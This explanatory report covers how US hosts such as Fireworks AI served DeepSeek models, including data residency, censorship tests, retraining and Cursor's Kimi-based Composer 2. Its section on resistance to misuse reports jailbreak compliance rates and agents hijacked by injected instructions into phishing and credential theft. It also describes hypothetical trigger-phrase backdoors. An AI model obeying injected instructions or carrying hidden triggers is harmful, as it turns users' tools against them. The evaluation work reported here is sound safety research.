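A developer at a company that pays the surcharge can still send a request to the ordinary service by mistake. As of 1 September 2026, Fireworks AI's *Data residency* described a setting for enterprise accounts that rejects every request outside the chosen region. The setting is off by default and does not reroute requests. It also blocks Fireworks' model-routing service, FireRouter, which can pass requests to other providers whose locations Fireworks doesn't control.

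None of this shows where an R1 prompt went in January 2025, when Fireworks had different machines. The Equal Experts report is the closest evidence in time, and it places the Fireworks servers for Cursor's own models in the US, Europe and Asia in April 2025. Even if that is right, Fireworks could still have kept the DeepSeek models in one country.

### What outsiders could check

It was easiest to check which companies handled the data. Many software companies publish a list of subprocessors, the outside firms that process customer data for them. In *Cursor*, the developer Willison (2025) called such lists a loose "view source" for a company's infrastructure and gave Cursor's list, which included Fireworks, as an example. However, these lists are the company's own statements and don't always cover the product in question. Cursor's entry for Fireworks described Cursor's own custom models and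 didn't specifically mention DeepSeek.

Cursor also ruled out Chinese infrastructure and Chinese subprocessors. Cursor's *Security*, as of 31 August 2026, added that none of its subprocessors used Chinese companies either, "to our knowledge". That qualification is reasonable because Cursor can't see everything its suppliers do. Fireworks AI describes its service as running on several clouds, so "their own equipment" probably included machines rented from other companies.

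Buying through a larger company doesn't necessarily reduce the number of companies that handle a prompt. Microsoft's Azure catalogue page *FW DeepSeek V3.1* lists that later DeepSeek model as running on Fireworks' infrastructure.

By mid-2025 Fireworks was advertising SOC 2 Type II compliance. For a SOC 2 Type II report, an outside auditor examines whether a company's security controls worked over a period of time. By 2026 Cursor also had one, which it offered on request along with a summary of its latest penetration test, in which outside specialists try to break in. An auditor might well catch a host that routinely logged prompts after promising not to, if the audit covered that promise. But auditors check samples and procedures, and would not normally trace an individual R1 request to a building in Ohio.

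Users could learn very little about where their prompts went by watching their own network traffic. The editor connects to Cursor's servers, which build the final prompt and forward it, so users can't see the connection to Fireworks from their computers. Even a direct customer of Fireworks sees only the address that receives the request, and the GPUs could be somewhere else.

A direct customer could ask Fireworks to put the retention rule and server location in a contract, and claim damages if Fireworks broke it. Cursor had a privacy and security agreement with Fireworks, but it has not said whether the agreement specified a country. Cursor's users had no contract with Fireworks, and in January 2025 they had to trust the statement that the models were hosted "in the US".

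## Chinese models inside American companies

Hebbia, which sells software that lets finance firms query large collections of documents, offered its customers DeepSeek's models through Fireworks. The fullest account of how a Fireworks customer used the service is Asplund's *Fireworks AI customer at Hebbia*, an interview for Sacra with a former product manager who worked on the project. Nobody else from Hebbia has confirmed the manager's recollections.

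DeepSeek prompted the project, and Hebbia began with only DeepSeek before adding some of Meta's Llama models. When Hebbia's chief executive or marketing team noticed excitement about a model on Twitter, the product team would check whether Fireworks had it. Adding a model took a couple of hours at most because Fireworks' API worked like OpenAI's.

The manager said that getting new models quickly mattered most. Amazon's Bedrock, which Hebbia had used before, had fewer open models, while Fireworks offered new ones "within the same day". The catalogue date for R1 fits that claim, but the date for V3 is four days after DeepSeek uploaded the weights. The manager also complained about slow responses from Together AI, but then said that Hebbia had never used it and that the opinion came from forums and colleagues' contacts, so the comparison with Amazon is stronger evidence. Price, which Fireworks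 had stressed in its January blog post, hardly mattered to Hebbia.

The chief information officers who approved purchases cared who ran the models, but Hebbia's analysts didn't. Hebbia told the officers that it could offer open models securely and that DeepSeek would keep none of their data. The manager did not mention American servers in this pitch. In fact, one of Fireworks' advantages was that it could switch between regions when something failed, which suited a company with customers around the world.

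Some users were still "terrified" that their data would somehow reach DeepSeek. The manager said these users knew little about AI and stayed worried even after being told that Hebbia was in effect hosting the model itself.

Few customers used DeepSeek much once they had it. The manager called the open models "more of a novelty" and said their traffic was tiny beside the 50 to 100 billion tokens that Hebbia sent to other providers. The manager did not say over what period. Some users got good results extracting terms from documents, but the models seem to have helped Hebbia mainly in sales, because it could promise customers almost any model while some competitors offered only OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

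Early reports of demand may overstate use, because customers who ask for a model may not go on to use it. Feldman, the chief executive of Cerebras, told Meyer on 30 January 2025 that business customers had "crushed" his company with demand for DeepSeek since R1's release, but he was also selling the model. Meyer's article did not mention Fireworks, but a week later Business Insider did, in a story about startups looking for a fast host.

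Hebbia's low usage may not have been typical either, especially later in the year. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that DeepSeek V3.1 received 97.5 million queries in its first four weeks on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosts. That was about 25% more than a comparable American open-weight model received in its first month.

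### Censorship in the app and in the weights

A company that runs R1 on an American server avoids any filters in DeepSeek's own service, but keeps whatever the model learned in training. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the filters or the training caused the political censorship that people saw in DeepSeek's app.

In *Was Zuck Right about Chinese AI Models*, published in his newsletter Interconnected, Kevin Xu reports asking DeepSeek whether anything politically significant had happened in China in 1989 and whether Xi Jinping was a good president. He found that DeepSeek's chat service refused both questions, while a copy on his laptop answered both. On Nebius, a host with data centres in Europe, the model refused the first question and answered the second in Chinese, in the style of a state news agency.

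Xu's results don't really support his conclusion that the censorship happened in the cloud. The copy on his laptop was V2, an older model, and Nebius had no obvious reason to censor answers on China's behalf. The refusal on Nebius suggests that the newer model had learned to refuse.

Fortune (2025) made a similar comparison on 27 January. On DeepSeek's website, R1 generated several paragraphs about human rights violations in Xinjiang and then replaced them with a stock message. Small distilled versions running on a laptop censored their answers much less consistently. But Fortune's comparison, like Xu's, changed the model as well as the server.

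Later studies examined DeepSeek's chat service and its model weights separately. In March 2025, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues sent 80 sensitive questions to DeepSeek's chat service and four other Chinese services, in English and two forms of written Chinese. They reported in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (2026) that some filters outside the models blocked questions before the model could answer, and others withheld answers the model had already written, which matches what Fortune saw. Questions and answers sent through R1 on Fireworks would not have passed through DeepSeek's filters.

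Censorship is also built into R1's weights. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected about 10,030 English prompts on subjects that are sensitive in China, keeping only those that R1 censored and that three other models did not flag as unsafe. For 97% of these prompts, R1 skipped its usual reasoning and gave a standard answer favourable to China. It refused the rest. When asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, for example, it replied that Taiwan had always been part of China. R1 behaved this way even when run on private machines with no connection to DeepSeek.

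Naseh and colleagues chose their prompts because R1 censored them, so their study can't show how often R1 does this. For *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked models a broader set of 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. In Chinese, DeepSeek's model refused about 36% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-4o never did. Models generally refused less in English, and the gap between Chinese and other models was much smaller on less sensitive topics.

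Most prompts at an American company have nothing to do with Chinese politics, but a business question can touch on the subject. Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship* gives the example of asking what would happen to Nvidia's share price if China invaded Taiwan. Hebbia's customers might well ask a similar question. According to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), one sensitive part in a longer prompt can make R1 drop its step-by-step reasoning.

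### Retraining the model

Because R1's weights are open, a company can retrain the model to change its answers. Perplexity did so in February 2025 and published the full-size model as R1 1776. According to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*, Perplexity's staff identified about 300 censored topics and collected 40,000 user prompts that had triggered censorship. They then trained R1 further on factual answers to such questions.

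In its description of *R1 1776*, Perplexity reports testing the model on more than 1,000 examples, with human reviewers and other AI models judging whether the answers were evasive or sanitized. The company says the model is free of R1's censorship and performs as well as R1 in mathematics and reasoning. Perplexity designed and ran these tests itself, and did not disclose exactly where its factual answers came from. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that R1's censorship is permanent.

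R1 1776 did nothing for people using the ordinary R1 on Fireworks. Retraining may also work better on refusals than on subtler bias, because a refusal or a slogan is easier to recognise, and so to train away, than an answer that leaves out an inconvenient fact. China Media Project's *DeepSeeking Truth* (2025) questioned the view, then common in Silicon Valley, that the problem was easy to fix.

Some newer evidence suggests that censorship doesn't always spread from one model to another. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the American AI company CTGT trained a new model on answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash and compared the two on 152 pairs of prompts. DeepSeek's model answered that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while the new model answered that there was. CTGT tested only one pair of models and doesn't know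 why the censorship didn't carry over.

### Resistance to misuse

In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published a broader test of DeepSeek's models. It compared R1, its May update R1-0528, and V3.1 on 19 benchmarks with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4.

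CAISI ran the weights itself instead of using DeepSeek's API, according to Ticong. Its safety results should therefore apply to the same models at Fireworks, unless Fireworks or the customer adds safeguards.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the largest differences were in resistance to misuse. Under a common jailbreaking technique, used to make a model do what it was trained to refuse, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested whether agents, which are models that can take actions with software tools, could be hijacked by an attacker's instructions encountered during a user's task. Agents based on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents based on leading American models. R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models.

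How much this matters depends on how a company uses the model. Deliberate misuse by users is a much bigger problem for a public chatbot than for an internal tool that summarizes contracts, although a contract from outside could contain hidden instructions. If the tool can't send email or run programs, the worst result is probably a misleading summary. In CAISI's simulations, hijacked agents that could do these things sent phishing emails and stole login details.

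On political questions, the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American ones. But the share was small in English. Ticong reports 5% for V3.1 in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models.

CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models were less capable. R1 solved 25% of the software tasks in SWE-bench Verified and V3.1 solved 55%, while Opus 4 solved 67%, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*. But gpt-oss, the only American open-weight model in the comparison, solved 43%, so a company that wanted an open model for programming had a good reason to choose a Chinese one. Among closed models, GPT-5-mini performed about as well as V3.1 and cost 35% less on average.

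The evaluation had a political purpose as well as a technical one. President Trump had told CAISI to test Chinese models in his AI Action Plan, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the results as proof that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". All four American models were newer than the original R1, which gave them an advantage in that comparison. CAISI did not test o1, which customers were comparing with R1 in January. Even so, the choice of models alone is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 94% to 8%.

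Chinese models can be built with stronger safeguards. In 2026, NIST reported that GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model, seemed to resist jailbreaking and hijacking better than the others CAISI had tested. But it also said that anyone who runs an open-weight model can bypass its safeguards.

American officials also worry about hidden behaviour. A developer could in theory train a model to write insecure code or misuse its tools only when a certain phrase appears in the prompt. Moving the weights to another server would not remove this behaviour, and ordinary tests could easily miss it. Albergotti writes that nobody has produced solid evidence that Chinese models contain backdoors that leak users' information.

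### What the government restricted

A ban on DeepSeek's app has little effect on Fireworks and may even send it customers, but a ban on DeepSeek's models would stop it from offering them.

The early measures applied to the government's own staff and equipment. Meyer mentions that by 30 January 2025 the US Navy had ordered its personnel to avoid DeepSeek. In February 2025 members of the House of Representatives introduced the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act. Judging by its title, the bill would not cover private companies' computers. But a rule against "DeepSeek" might cover any copy of its models, so a government contractor could not assume that R1 was acceptable just because an American company hosted it.

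By 2026 the debate had shifted to the models themselves. *Red Lines*, a think tank report from June 2026, called advanced Chinese AI, including models that anyone can download, a serious and growing threat to national security. In July Albergotti described an active debate within the Trump administration about Chinese open models. Jane Horvath, a lawyer and former chief privacy officer at Apple, thought CTGT's results cast doubt on the case for a ban and compared the models to "raw materials". Fireworks still had a DeepSeek model on its price list in November 2026.

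### Cursor and Kimi K2.5

Open weights also let a company build its own model on top of someone else's, as Cursor did with another Chinese model. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* points out that businesses can modify such models while keeping control of their data.

In March 2026 Cursor launched Composer 2, a coding model, without mentioning that it had started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Users found references to Kimi and pressed Cursor for an explanation. Cursor confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*.

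In a statement of 20 March (reproduced in Willison, 2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said it was proud that Kimi had provided the foundation. It added that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks for training and inference, under "an authorized commercial partnership".

Fireworks AI confirms its part and gives more detail. Cursor trained Composer 2 partly by reinforcement learning on whole programming sessions, in which the model edits files, runs commands and reacts to errors. Each session requires inference, which Fireworks supplied from three or four groups of machines around the world. As training changed the model, those machines received compressed updates instead of the full weights, which cut the data transferred by about 98%. Federico Cassano, a research lead at Cursor, said the company preferred to have its engineers improve the training rather than build an inference system.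 Fireworks had run finished Chinese models for Cursor in January 2025, and was now helping Cursor turn one into its own product.

The complaint was also different. In January 2025 Cursor's users could see that they were choosing R1 or V3, and they wanted to know who ran the models and where. In 2026 anyone could find Fireworks on Cursor's published list of suppliers, but Cursor had not told users where the model came from. American hosting doesn't resolve that complaint, because an employee whose company forbids Chinese models can't follow the rule if the product doesn't name its base model. Bau Lab's *Auditing AI Bias* had similarly argued, within days of R1's release, when engineers were already building it into other products, that users would need to know what model was inside them.

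Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, replied that only about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 went into the base model, and the rest into Cursor's own training. That supports the claim that Composer 2 was much more than a renamed Kimi. It is little help in judging which of Kimi's habits survived, because extensive training on code may not change a model's political answers. When NIST tested an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, its answers agreed with about 26% of the Chinese government's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. For a programming tool with mostly English-speaking users, this is probably a small problem.

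*Cursor’s new coding model rides on Kimi K2.5* reports that Aman Sanger, a Cursor co-founder, admitted "it was a miss to not mention the Kimi base" and promised to do better with the next model. The omission doesn't seem to have hurt Cursor much commercially. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that in April SpaceX obtained the right to buy the company for $60 billion.
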